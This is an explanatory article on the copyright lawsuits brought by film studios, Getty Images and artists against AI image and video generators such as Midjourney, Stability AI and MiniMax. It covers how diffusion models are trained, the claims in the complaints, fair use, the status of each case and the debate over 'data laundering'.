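# Lawsuits by Disney and other rights-holders against AI image and video generators

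## What is copied when an image or video generator is built and used?

An image or video generator makes pictures or clips from a user's text or image request. Since 2023 photo agencies, artists and film studios have sued several companies behind these generators, claiming that they copied protected works without permission, both to build the models and in the pictures the models produce. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the generator Stable Diffusion, and a group of artists sued Stability AI and others at about the same time. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an image generator. This was the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Warner Bros. has since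 sued Midjourney too, and the three studios have together sued MiniMax, a Chinese company with a video generator. The main defence open to the companies is fair use, a US rule that allows some unlicensed copying.

"Copying" can mean several different acts here, which a single film still can illustrate. In January 2024 the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published Midjourney pictures that closely resembled stills from Disney's *Avengers: Infinity War*. Disney and Universal reprinted some of these pictures in their complaint in *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Midjourney, Inc.* (2025). How such a still might have reached Midjourney's model was not public when the studios sued, so they inferred the steps from the company's public remarks and common industry practice. The account below describes that common practice. Much of it comes from *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence,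 Part 3* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright.

### From the web to the training data

A developer first needs a very large number of pictures. Programs called scrapers go from page to page on the web and save the images they find, and other tools download whole videos from streaming sites. A developer can also start from a dataset that someone else has assembled. LAION-5B, a well-known dataset from a non-profit organisation, contains links and captions but no image files. Its makers say they downloaded and processed the images, then discarded them, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the images again.

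Each picture needs a caption, because captions later connect a user's words to an image. The caption may be text from the web page where the picture appeared, or a description written by a person or another AI model. For the *Avengers* still, it might be something like "Thanos in Avengers: Infinity War".

LAION's makers then filtered about 50 billion pairs of images and texts, removing 90% of them, including those with very short captions, tiny images, or images that software judged a poor match for their text. They also used software to estimate whether each image carried a watermark, and flagged the image as unsafe when the probability passed 80%. Getty nevertheless alleges that Stability AI trained its model on LAION data and that the model has produced pictures with distorted Getty watermarks.

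Stable Diffusion's developer told the Copyright Office that it had trained the model on a filtered set of two billion image and caption pairs. It is unsettled whether a developer needs that many. Researchers at Cornell trained a model on about 70 million openly licensed images and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

By this stage the developer has made several copies of the still by saving it, moving it between storage systems, converting it to a standard format and placing it in a filtered subset. Before training, the developer copies the whole dataset again, to faster storage. During training, the computers load the pictures into memory in small batches.

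### How a diffusion model trains on the still

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into a picture that fits a description. Others predict an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words. Either kind of model is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, called weights. The Copyright Office illustrates this with the function 2*x* + 5, where the structure is *ax* + *b* and the weights are 2 and 5. Changing the weights changes the output for the same *x*. Large models have billions of weights, which start as random numbers.

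To a computer, the still is also a list of numbers, recording the colour of each point. Training on it goes like this:

1. The program mixes the still with random noise. In the standard recipe, noisy picture = √*a* × still + √(1 − *a*) × noise, where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the program picks afresh each time. With *a* near 1 the still is almost intact, and with *a* near 0 it is nearly all static.
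2. The model receives the noisy picture, the value of *a* and the caption, and calculates a guess at the noise that the program added.
3. The program compares the guess with the true noise and computes the error, usually the average squared difference.
4. It then moves every weight by a tiny amount in whatever direction would have made the error smaller.

It then moves on to the next picture. Each picture changes the weights very slightly, and the finished model is the sum of an immense number of these changes. Many models, including Stable Diffusion, train on compressed versions of the pictures, which saves a great deal of computing.

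Learning to predict the noise in an image can teach a model what film characters look like, because separating noise from picture requires some information about what the picture is likely to look like. When the image is nearly all noise, the caption is almost the only clue left, and the error falls only if the model's weights link the word "Thanos" to a heavy jaw and purple skin.

### From a prompt to an output

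After training, the company puts the model inside a service. When a user types a prompt, the program starts from random noise, and the model estimates which part of the noise does not belong in a picture matching the prompt. The program removes some of that part and runs the model again, typically for tens of rounds, until a clean picture, called the output, is left. The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise is different.

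The prompt steers every round. Many systems strengthen its pull by having the model make two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and then exaggerating the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A value of *w* above 1 pushes the picture harder towards the words, at some cost in variety.

An ordinary diffusion model does not open the original file of the still at any point in this process. Disney and Universal say the service "accessed the data about Disney's Copyrighted Works" that it stores, but their characterisation of the weights is contested.

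Most outputs do not match any particular training picture, but some come very close to one. Memorisation is a model's ability to closely reproduce a training item, as opposed to general features of many items. The Copyright Office gives the example of a model that, when prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced an almost identical version of a portrait from its training data. Research suggests that several conditions make memorisation more likely, including a large number of weights in the model, duplicates in the training data, repeated training on the same item, and unusual pictures. A famous film still is a plausible candidate, since the same image can appear on thousands of web pages, and slightly different crops of it can survive the removal of duplicates.

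A generator can produce a character that the user did not ask for. According to the studios, Midjourney produced an image of Spider-Man from the prompt "Superhero fight scene".

Companies can use guardrails, which are filters or rules that block certain outputs. Some filters reject a prompt before it reaches the model, and others check the finished picture before the user sees it. Developers can also train the model further to avoid some content, or give it hidden instructions. The Copyright Office notes that none of these methods is infallible.

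### Video

A video generator that uses diffusion applies the same method to a whole clip. In training, the program adds noise to all the frames, and the model learns to estimate the noise in all of them together, using a caption of the scene. The model must also learn how frames relate. For example, a cape that is red in one frame should be red in the next, and a thrown object should keep moving. The network therefore has parts that compare positions across time as well as within each frame. To generate a video, the program starts with noise for the full length of the clip and removes it from all the frames together, which keeps a character's face from changing halfway through.

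A video also contains much more material than a still image. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second has 172,800 frames, and a developer who trains on it copies the motion, camera work and editing as well as the individual pictures.

### The three points where copying may occur

In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) divide the building and use of a generator into eight stages, from the making of the original artwork to the adjustments developers make after release. They point out that different companies may carry out different stages.

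Copying is hardest to deny when developers collect works and train a model on them. The Copyright Office concluded that assembling a dataset of copyrighted works clearly involves the owner's right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting the files afterwards does not change the fact that they were copied. Very brief copies may not count, because the law requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court found that software loaded into a computer's working memory met this requirement, and another found that a stream of television held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not. This uncertainty rarely matters for generators, since the developer has usually saved full copies already.

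**The weights.** If a model has memorised a still, its weights may be a copy of that still, and so may every duplicate of the model. The parties disagree about this, and the answer may vary from picture to picture. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that the patterns in a model can range from very abstract to very specific.

**The output.** A generated picture that closely resembles the still, or the character in it, may infringe whatever happened earlier.

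Disney and Universal plead training and output as separate infringements. A court could excuse the training and still hold that a generated picture of Thanos infringes, or the reverse. The two claims can also involve different defendants, because a company that downloads someone else's finished model has the weights and may produce outputs but may never have handled a training image.

The Copyright Office's legal views are advisory, so judges can reject them. The Office issued the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version and promised a final one soon. In July 2025, after the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, HHR Art Law noted in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) that no final version had appeared.

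### The owner's rights, and who answers for infringing them

To show infringement under US law, a plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that someone copied original elements of the work. "Copying" here is shorthand for violating any of the owner's exclusive rights, which stand in section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*. For films and pictures they are:

- to reproduce the work in copies;
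- to prepare derivative works, meaning adaptations based on it;
- to distribute copies to the public;
- to perform the work publicly, which for a film means showing its images in sequence or playing its sound;
- to display the work publicly, including "the individual images of a motion picture".

A sixth right concerns digital transmission of sound recordings. Violating any one of these rights infringes copyright. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act gives the example of a printer who infringes by reproducing copies, even without selling them. A company that copies works for training but does not distribute them is in a similar position, unless it has a defence. The same report explains that imitation can infringe as well as exact duplication, if it takes the author's expression and not merely the ideas. A generated still may involve the display right, and a generated clip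 the performance right.

Direct infringement is doing one of these things without permission. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement. The House report's example is a person who lawfully obtains a copy of a film and then makes a business of renting it out for unauthorised public showings. Secondary liability has two main forms. Vicarious liability applies to a party that has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. Contributory infringement applies to a party that contributes to the infringement in a way the law treats as culpable. One version of it is inducement, where the party actively encourages others to infringe, for example through advertising.

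The distinction between direct and secondary infringement matters for generators because a user types the prompt and the company's machines make the picture. Disney and Universal claim that Midjourney infringes directly. They also plead both forms of secondary liability in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the copies. They drafted those secondary claims before the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider's responsibility for its customers' piracy, in March 2026.

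### Fair use

Proving copying does not settle a case, because the defendant can still argue fair use. The burden of proof is then on the defendant. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts ask whether the use is commercial, and whether it serves a different purpose from the original.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Creative works such as films generally get stronger protection than factual ones.
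3. **The amount used.** This covers both how much of the work the defendant took and how important that part was to the whole.
4. **The effect on the market.** The use weighs against the defendant if it harms the potential market for the work or its value.

Judges weigh these together rather than counting them. They also look at the specific use in dispute, so they can reach different conclusions about copying for training and copying in an output.

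### The stages of a US lawsuit

A case starts with a **complaint**, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and legal claims. Much of what the public knows about these disputes comes from complaints, which give one side's account. Disney and Universal make many of their statements about Midjourney's training "on information and belief", meaning they believe the statements are true but lack first-hand knowledge.

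The defendant may reply with a **motion to dismiss**, a request to end the case early. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a violation of the law. A plaintiff who survives this motion has therefore proved nothing, though news reports often present the ruling as a victory on the merits. In 2024, in the artists' case *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim against a company that had only downloaded and used a finished model. The judge found that the artists had sufficiently alleged that protected parts of their works remained inside the model, but did not decide whether any did.

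**Discovery** follows, when each side must hand over relevant documents and data. This is often the most important stage for a plaintiff who has never seen the training data, and Disney and Universal say in their complaint that they will use it to find out how Midjourney trained its models. Either side can then ask for **summary judgment**, a decision without trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. A judge can decide fair use this way if the parties agree on what happened and disagree only about its legal meaning.

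Any remaining claims go to trial, where the plaintiff must show that its account of the infringement is more likely true than not. Disney and Universal have asked for a jury. The losing side can appeal, and the parties can settle at any point.

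## Who has sued, what do they allege, and where do the cases stand?

None of the main American cases against image and video generators had reached trial by 6 December 2026. Getty's case against Stability AI did go to trial in London, and in November 2025 the judge rejected most of Getty's claims. The table lists the main cases in the order they were filed.

| Plaintiffs and defendants | Court | Filed | Latest status |
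|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Andersen and other artists v. Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | Northern District of California | January 2023 | Summary-judgment hearing moved to 17 February 2027 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London | January 2023 | Most claims rejected, November 2025 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Delaware, then Northern District of California | February 2023, refiled August 2025 | Back at the complaint stage, August 2025 |
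| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | Central District of California | 11 June 2025 | Midjourney's motion on contributory infringement awaiting a ruling after its last brief, 25 August 2026 |
| Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | Central District of California | September 2025 | Part of the Disney case since 4 November 2025 |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. MiniMax | Central District of California | 16 September 2025 | Judge refused to dismiss, 22 May 2026 |

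The Northern District is the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The Central District covers Los Angeles, where most of the studios are headquartered.

### The artists, Getty and three other suits

The artists' case is a proposed class action, in which a few people ask to represent everyone in the same position. Andersen, a cartoonist, and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt for copying artists' work from the web without permission. DeviantArt is an online art community that had built its own generator on Stable Diffusion.

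Judge William Orrick threw out most of this first complaint in October 2023 and left only a direct infringement claim against Stability AI. The artists rewrote it, adding more plaintiffs and a new defendant, Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Orrick let copyright claims go forward against all four companies, including a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe. The hearing in February 2027 could produce an early American ruling on whether training an image generator is fair use.

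Getty accuses Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its photographs, with their captions, to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, a British company, disputed the Delaware court's jurisdiction, and the two sides argued over this for much of the next two years. In August 2025, two and a half years after its first American filing, Getty dropped the Delaware case and filed again in Northern California.

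Three other suits concern generated pictures. Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla in October 2024 over a picture at a Tesla launch event. Alcon believes a generator made the picture from an image of its film. It accuses Tesla of using a generator, while most of the other cases target the companies that make them. A photographer and several illustrators, including Andersen, sued Google over its generator Imagen in April 2024, and the court later joined their case to one by book authors. Evox, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability AI in July 2026.

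### The pictures in the Midjourney complaint

Disney and Universal built their complaint around comparisons for 31 prompts, each pairing Midjourney's output with an official image of the character it resembles. Neither a reader nor a juror would need technical knowledge to compare the images.

Some of the prompts are just a title, such as "The Boss Baby". Others put a character in a scene, as in "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard". Eleven of the 31 use words such as "screenshot", "screencap" or "movie still" to get something like a frame from a film. One of these, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", produced a picture of the Wookiee from *Star Wars*. This wording produces pictures that look very much like the studios' own footage, but it also lets Midjourney argue that the user asked for a copy.

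The studios have an answer to that, because some of their prompts name no character at all. The single word "Pixar" gave Sulley, the blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.* They also reprint eight results from the article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen that published the *Avengers* pictures. Here are some of those prompts and the characters that appeared:

| Prompt (settings left out) | Characters in the output |
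|---|---|
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |

Some of these examples are stronger than others. A yellow cartoon character in goggles and overalls almost fully describes a Minion, so a human illustrator might well have drawn one too. The prompts "animated toys" and "screencap" are much harder for Midjourney to explain away, since a user could type either without any particular film in mind.

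The exhibits show what Midjourney's service can produce but give little indication of how often ordinary customers get such pictures. The studios do not state who typed the 31 prompts, but Disney's lawyer had earlier written to Midjourney about outputs "that we have collected". Lawyers pick their best examples, and Midjourney wanted to see the prompts that had not led to anything in the complaint. In June 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Disney to disclose them, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), on law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog.

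Disney and Universal cite Midjourney's "Explore" page, a public gallery of images made for subscribers, to show that customers make these pictures too. They reproduce the results of 32 searches there, for names from "Iron Man" to "Kung Fu Panda", and each search returned pictures of the character. The gallery also shows the prompt for each picture, which visitors can copy. The studios argue that the page is advertising and proves that Midjourney knows what its service produces.

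They add posts from Reddit, where users shared Midjourney pictures of Deadpool, Shrek and others. The posts are meant to prove that the characters attract paying customers, but they are weak evidence of this. A post of a battle-damaged Stormtrooper had 22 votes and one comment, and one of Darth Vader had 116 votes and ten comments, while Midjourney reportedly had nearly 21 million users in September 2024. The gallery is better evidence, because Midjourney runs it.

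The registrations attached to the complaint cover films, television episodes and shorts, from *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* in 1937 to *Mufasa: The Lion King* in January 2025. To rely on the official images in the other column, the studios claim that each registration also protects the main characters in the work. They need that protection because most of the exhibits show a familiar character in a new scene and do not reproduce a particular frame.

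### "A virtual vending machine"

Disney and Universal call Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine", a comparison that expresses much of their legal theory. The owner of a vending machine chooses and sells the stock, and the customer only presses a button. On this view, Midjourney chose which works to copy into its model and now sells copies of them, so it infringes directly whatever its subscribers type.

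The studios say that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to license their characters. A company that wants Darth Vader on a poster has to negotiate a licence with Disney, while a Midjourney user pays a few cents at most for each image. Midjourney's plans cost between $10 and $120 a month, and the cheapest covers roughly 200 images. Midjourney reportedly took in $300 million in 2024.

The studios also allege that Midjourney infringed through training more than once. David Holz, its founder and chief executive, described version 6 as the third model the company had trained from scratch, and the studios infer that Midjourney copied their films again for each major new version. If a court accepts this, it would have several disputes about training to consider instead of one, and a version released after Disney complained would look worse for Midjourney than the earlier ones.

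Midjourney was about to release a video generator when the studios sued. They argued that Midjourney was probably already training the generator on their films, and asked the court to block its release unless it had protections against copying.

### Filters that already exist

Midjourney refuses subscribers' requests for violence or nudity and shows a message from what it calls its "AI Moderator". Its community standards also prohibit hate speech, content that misleads about public figures, and imagery that people might find culturally insensitive.

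Disney and Universal argue that the company could treat their characters the same way, by filtering both prompts and finished pictures. They say other AI services already do this.

Filtering prompts is easy but leaves gaps, as the studios' own exhibits show. A list of forbidden names would stop "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" but let "animated toys" through. Catching the second prompt would require checking the generated picture with software that can recognise a very large number of characters in any pose or style. The studios do not name the other services in their complaint or give figures on how well those services' filters work, so it is hard to judge how "simple" the measures would be in practice.

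The allegation matters even if no filter is perfect, because Midjourney built a system to block some kinds of picture. The studios cite that system as evidence that the company controls its outputs, which is part of the test for vicarious liability. They also use it to argue that the infringement is wilful, because the company could have reduced it and chose not to.

### The letters

Disney wrote to Holz on 4 November 2024 through Jenner & Block, the law firm that later filed the suit. The letter included pictures of the Simpsons, Spider-Man, Buzz Lightyear and others. Disney asked Midjourney to identify the Disney works it had trained on or, failing that, to disclose all its sources; to stop copying Disney works unless it obtained a licence; and to say what steps, if any, it had taken to prevent copying.

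According to Disney and Universal, Midjourney replied on 11 December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, and Disney heard nothing more. On 3 April 2025 Midjourney released version 7.

Universal sent a similar letter on 30 May 2025 and received no reply, though this matters less because Universal sued only twelve days later. Disney's letter had gone without a proper answer for seven months, and the studios say that some of the pictures in their complaint date from after the letters. That makes it difficult for Midjourney to claim that it did not know about Disney's characters. Knowledge also affects damages, because a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

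### MiniMax and the "Hollywood studio in your pocket"

Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately in early September 2025 over characters such as Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo. Later that month it joined Disney and Universal in a suit over Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos. In Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), twelve studio companies sue Hailuo's developer, MiniMax, and two related firms, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology and Nanonoble. The studios describe Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology as MiniMax's parent or the company behind the name. Nanonoble is a Singapore company that Apple's App Store lists as the app's developer.

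The complaint again shows prompts, outputs and official images side by side. Three of the prompts are identical to ones in the Midjourney complaint, including "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". In others, the lawyers asked for scenes that appear in no film, such as "Darth Vader and Yoda sitting at a table having a drink together". For many of the Warner characters, they added "animated 2d cartoon" to the prompt.

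Most of the outputs are video clips, and for each clip the studios allege that MiniMax reproduced, displayed and publicly performed the work. They do not allege public performance for the still images.

The studios have also changed how they describe the model. In the first complaint, they allege that Midjourney "accessed the data" about their works that its service stores. In the second, they allege that MiniMax "used the data" that is "embodied within the Hailuo AI model". The newer wording is closer to the Copyright Act's definition of copies as objects in which a work is fixed, and it better fits how diffusion models work.

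The MiniMax case differs from the others because of the company's advertising. MiniMax promotes Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery reprint several of its advertisements in their complaint. One on Instagram showed the Joker, one on the Chinese app WeChat showed a Minion, and another used videos of Groot, Rocket Raccoon, Spider-Man and Supergirl to invite people to subscribe. MiniMax also puts its own logo on many of the clips, and only paying users can remove it. A new free account came with 500 credits, enough for 20 six-second videos.

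MiniMax's use of Spider-Man in its own marketing is much stronger evidence that it encouraged infringement than Midjourney's Explore page is, because Midjourney can say that its subscribers filled the page.

The studios also use the slogan to argue that an American court can hear their case against companies in Shanghai and Singapore. That question did not arise with Midjourney, which has its headquarters in California. The studios say the slogan is a sign that MiniMax aims to compete with them in Los Angeles. They also cite MiniMax's sales in dollars through American app stores, its US trademark applications, and terms of service that send disputes to the courts of the United States or Singapore. They say that copies of the clips sit on American servers run by Cloudflare, which speeds up websites by storing files close to visitors.

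The studios make the same point about filters, since Hailuo blocks violence and nudity, and say MiniMax did not act on their request to stop. As with Midjourney, they object to both the training and the outputs. The judge found both claims plausible in May 2026, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026).

### Why the studios lead with outputs

Book authors had been suing chatbot makers since 2023, mostly over the use of their books in training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs did not claim that the chatbot Claude had given users copies of their books. The judge gave weight to this when he ruled, on 23 June 2025, that training on the books was fair use. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where tests had extracted no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's model. The artists suing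 Stability AI had a similar weakness at first, because they conceded in their original complaint that an output was unlikely to closely match any specific training image.

Disney and Universal filed before either of those June rulings, but their complaint avoids the problem. They argue from the copies the generator produces back to the training. This is easier for them than for a novelist, because almost anyone can recognise Darth Vader in a single picture, even in a scene that no film contains, while nobody would recognise a novel from one generated sentence.

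By leading with outputs, the studios raise the question of whether the company or the person who typed the prompt makes the copy, which a suit only about training would avoid. Winning on outputs alone might also achieve little. If a court ruled against the outputs but allowed the training, Midjourney could add filters and keep a model trained on the studios' films. The studios therefore also need the training claim, which relies more on inference.

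### Midjourney's answer

Midjourney responded in August 2025 by filing an answer, whereas MiniMax later responded by asking the judge to dismiss the case against it. Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It argued that copyright does not give an owner complete control over a work, and that training a model to learn statistical patterns from public images is lawful. It also said that its users must agree not to infringe, and that people have legitimate reasons to picture a famous character, such as fan art or social commentary. It accused the studios of inconsistency, saying that they use generative AI themselves and that some of their employees appeared to be Midjourney subscribers.

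The first two arguments are still central to the case, but the third has so far helped Midjourney little. The magistrate judge found Disney's own use of AI irrelevant to fair use and largely refused Midjourney's request for documents about it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. In July 2026, Midjourney pursued the argument about users further by asking for judgment on the contributory infringement claim, according to the legal news service MLex (*Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026).

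### Schedules and mediation

Judge John Kronstadt is overseeing the Midjourney litigation. On 4 November 2025 he joined the Warner Bros. suit to the Disney one "for all purposes, including trial", according to the docket entry in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc* (2025). If the suits go to trial, a single trial will cover all three studios.

In October 2025, Disney, Universal and Midjourney filed their *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which proposed timetables for the case. The proposals ran into 2027, according to Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025), so a trial before then was unlikely. Judge Kronstadt set the pretrial schedule a few weeks later.

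Judge Kronstadt also sent the parties to private mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides look for a settlement but cannot impose one. The deadline was 19 August 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). The parties chose Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge of the same court, as the mediator. The order may be routine, since the Central District expects the parties in most civil cases to try some form of settlement procedure, and these parties had agreed to mediation. Graphic Policy found the move a little surprising and wondered whether a settlement was close.

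Neither side had announced a settlement by 6 December 2026. Mediation is confidential, so it is not publicly known how far the talks went or when they took place. The litigation continued, and Midjourney filed its last written argument on contributory infringement on 25 August, six days after the deadline, as MLex reported in *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). As of 6 December, the latest development reported by the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World was an agreement that Midjourney would hand over the datasets it used to train its video models. The blog had reported no ruling on the contributory infringement motion.

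On 19 December 2025 the judge in the studios' case against MiniMax threatened to dismiss it because 90 days had passed since they filed, as Levy (2025) reported in *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. Plaintiffs in federal court normally have 90 days to deliver the complaint to a defendant, although this limit does not apply to defendants abroad. The studios responded on 24 December, five days before the judge's deadline, and the case continued. On 22 May 2026 the judge refused MiniMax's request to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). At that point, no judge had ruled on whether the studios' claims in their older suit against Midjourney were legally sufficient.

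## What is data laundering, and did it happen here?

The studios have to infer much of their claim about training, partly because the pictures may have been gathered for research by a university or non-profit, not by the company that sells the generator. Critics call this data laundering, though some also use the phrase for hiding where training data came from. Stable Diffusion closely fits the first meaning. Midjourney's founder has openly said that the company trained on pictures scraped from the web, but no public evidence shows that it had researchers collect them. Neither point decides a lawsuit, because liability depends on who copied what and for what purpose.

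### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase caught on through Andy Baio's *AI Data Laundering* (2022), an essay by an American blogger and programmer. Money launderers pass illegal income through an honest business until it looks clean. Baio saw something similar happening with pictures and videos, in roughly these steps:

1. A university or non-profit collects a very large number of works from the web for research, without asking the owners.
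2. A company pays for the work or supplies the computing.
3. The researchers publish the dataset, or a model trained on it, often under a licence that allows commercial use.
4. The company builds a product on the result and sells it.

Baio wrote that this "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He thought it unclear whether training on copyrighted works infringes, but expected copyright owners to have a harder case if the collecting and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

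The arrangement could help a company in two ways. Copyright law in many countries treats researchers more generously, and responsibility becomes harder to assign. An illustrator who complains to the seller may be told that a university trained the model, and the university may point to whoever assembled the data. The metaphor has a weakness, because money launderers intend to hide something, whereas a company may fund academic research for ordinary reasons and still benefit in these ways.

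### The chain behind Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was trained on images found through Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a large part of the web. LAION, a non-profit association in Germany, searched that archive for images with captions and published the links and captions as LAION-5B in March 2022. Stability AI supported LAION with money and computing power.

A research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich designed the model with a researcher from Runway, a company that sells video tools. Stability AI then supplied the computing to train it, about 150,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. The Munich researchers thanked the company for a "generous compute donation" on the page where they published their code. In August 2022 the partners released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, and Stability AI began selling access to the model through a website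 called DreamStudio.

This is the clearest example of Baio's pattern because one company supported the dataset, supplied the computing and sold the product, but the researchers openly named their data and their sponsor. The arrangement has not kept Stability AI out of court. When Judge Orrick dismissed most of the artists' first complaint in 2023, he kept only the claim that Stability AI had itself copied their pictures for training. Any protection would also cover only the early versions, because Stability AI itself trained version 2, which it released in November 2022.

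### WebVid and the first video models

Researchers at the University of Oxford built WebVid, a collection of captioned short videos. They wrote that they had scraped the videos from "the web", and that UK copyright exceptions for non-commercial research and private study authorised their use of the data. In September 2022 Meta announced Make-A-Video, a model that generates short clips from text, and listed WebVid among the model's training data.

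The software developer Simon Willison loaded the collection's published list of links into a database and found that all 10,727,582 led to the stock footage agency Shutterstock (*Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, 2022). As far as he could tell, the clips were Shutterstock's free, watermarked previews.

Meta's researchers also used 10 million clips from HD-VILA-100M, a collection that Microsoft Research Asia had drawn from YouTube, and 2.3 billion pictures from LAION. They had removed any LAION picture that was more than 50% likely to carry a watermark. WebVid, by contrast, appears to have consisted entirely of watermarked previews.

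The Oxford researchers' exception covered their own non-commercial work and could not simply pass to Meta. But Make-A-Video was a research demonstration when Meta announced it, with no product on sale, so the last of Baio's steps was missing. The phrase "the web" also obscured that everything came from a single company. Nothing suggests that the researchers meant to hide this, and anyone could discover it from the file they published.

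### What Midjourney's founder and developers said

In a 2022 interview with Forbes, Midjourney founder David Holz described the company's training data as "just a big scrape of the Internet", Digital Camera World reported in *Midjourney founder basically admits to copyright breaching and artists are angry*. He said "We weren't picky" and that the company, like everybody else in the field, used published open datasets.

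Holz also acknowledged that Midjourney had not sought consent from living artists or permission to use copyrighted work, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I*. He said there was no way to trace a picture found online to its owner automatically. One artist replied on X that every piece they processed in Photoshop carried copyright and contact details in the file. That only partly answers Holz, since many pictures online lack such details.

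This interview is some of the best public evidence about Midjourney's training, because the company's chief executive admitted using unlicensed work. But he did not name any dataset or film. He was open about the scraping, so the interview does little to support a charge of concealment.

The developers' messages are harder to interpret. In February 2022, before Midjourney opened to the public, Holz posted a list of names on the chat service Discord and said users could put them in prompts. He described it as "4000 artist names, 1000 styles", according to court documents quoted in Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public*. Lawyers for the artists suing Midjourney filed part of the list in court in November 2023. On 31 December, Jon Lam, an artist at the game company Riot Games, posted screenshots of the chat on X and wrote that the developers had been "caught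 discussing laundering", as DesignTAXI reported in *Google Sheet Naming 16K Artists Whose Work Was Used To Train Midjourney*.

People then confused two lists. The court exhibit has about 4,700 names. A longer spreadsheet that also circulated online has about 16,000 "proposed additions", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Art Newspaper's headline, *Leaked names of 16,000 artists used to train Midjourney AI* (2024), went further than the evidence, because a proposal to add a name does not show that anyone trained on that artist's work.

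Even the shorter list is not a record of training pictures. Holz said the names came from Wikipedia and the fantasy card game Magic: The Gathering, according to ICv2, a trade news site for comics and games, so someone could have compiled the list without opening an image file. But if an artist's name in a prompt reliably produces pictures in that artist's style, the model has learned to connect the two, probably from training pictures captioned with the name. Imitating a style is not in itself infringement, because copyright does not protect style.

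Hyperallergic reported that the screenshots include messages, attributed to the software developer Brad Templeton, warning Holz that training on real artists' work might create a "copyright problem". These messages may matter more in court because, if genuine, they show that Holz knew of the legal risk in early 2022, which could support a claim that later infringement was wilful.

The messages that Hyperallergic and Smithsonian Magazine describe concern names and styles, and do not show a university or non-profit gathering data for Midjourney. They also predate the versions that Disney and Universal complain about by a year or more, so the datasets Midjourney has agreed to hand over for its video models should be more informative.

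### Who answers for the copies in US law

US copyright law has no offence of data laundering. Each party that copies a work is responsible for its own copies, so a plaintiff has to identify who made copies at each step.

A list of links does little to protect the company that trains on it, because the company makes new copies when it downloads the pictures. A finished model offers the seller better protection, because if researchers did all the training, the seller may never have handled a training picture. The copyright owner must then argue that the model's weights are a copy, or that the seller shares responsibility for the researchers' copying. The second argument is easier to make against a company that paid for the computing than against one that found the model online.

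Fair use also depends on the purpose of the copying. The Copyright Act includes research among its examples, and a university that copies pictures to study them has a better defence than a company preparing a product. But a company that makes its own copies has to defend them on the basis of its own purpose, not the university's.

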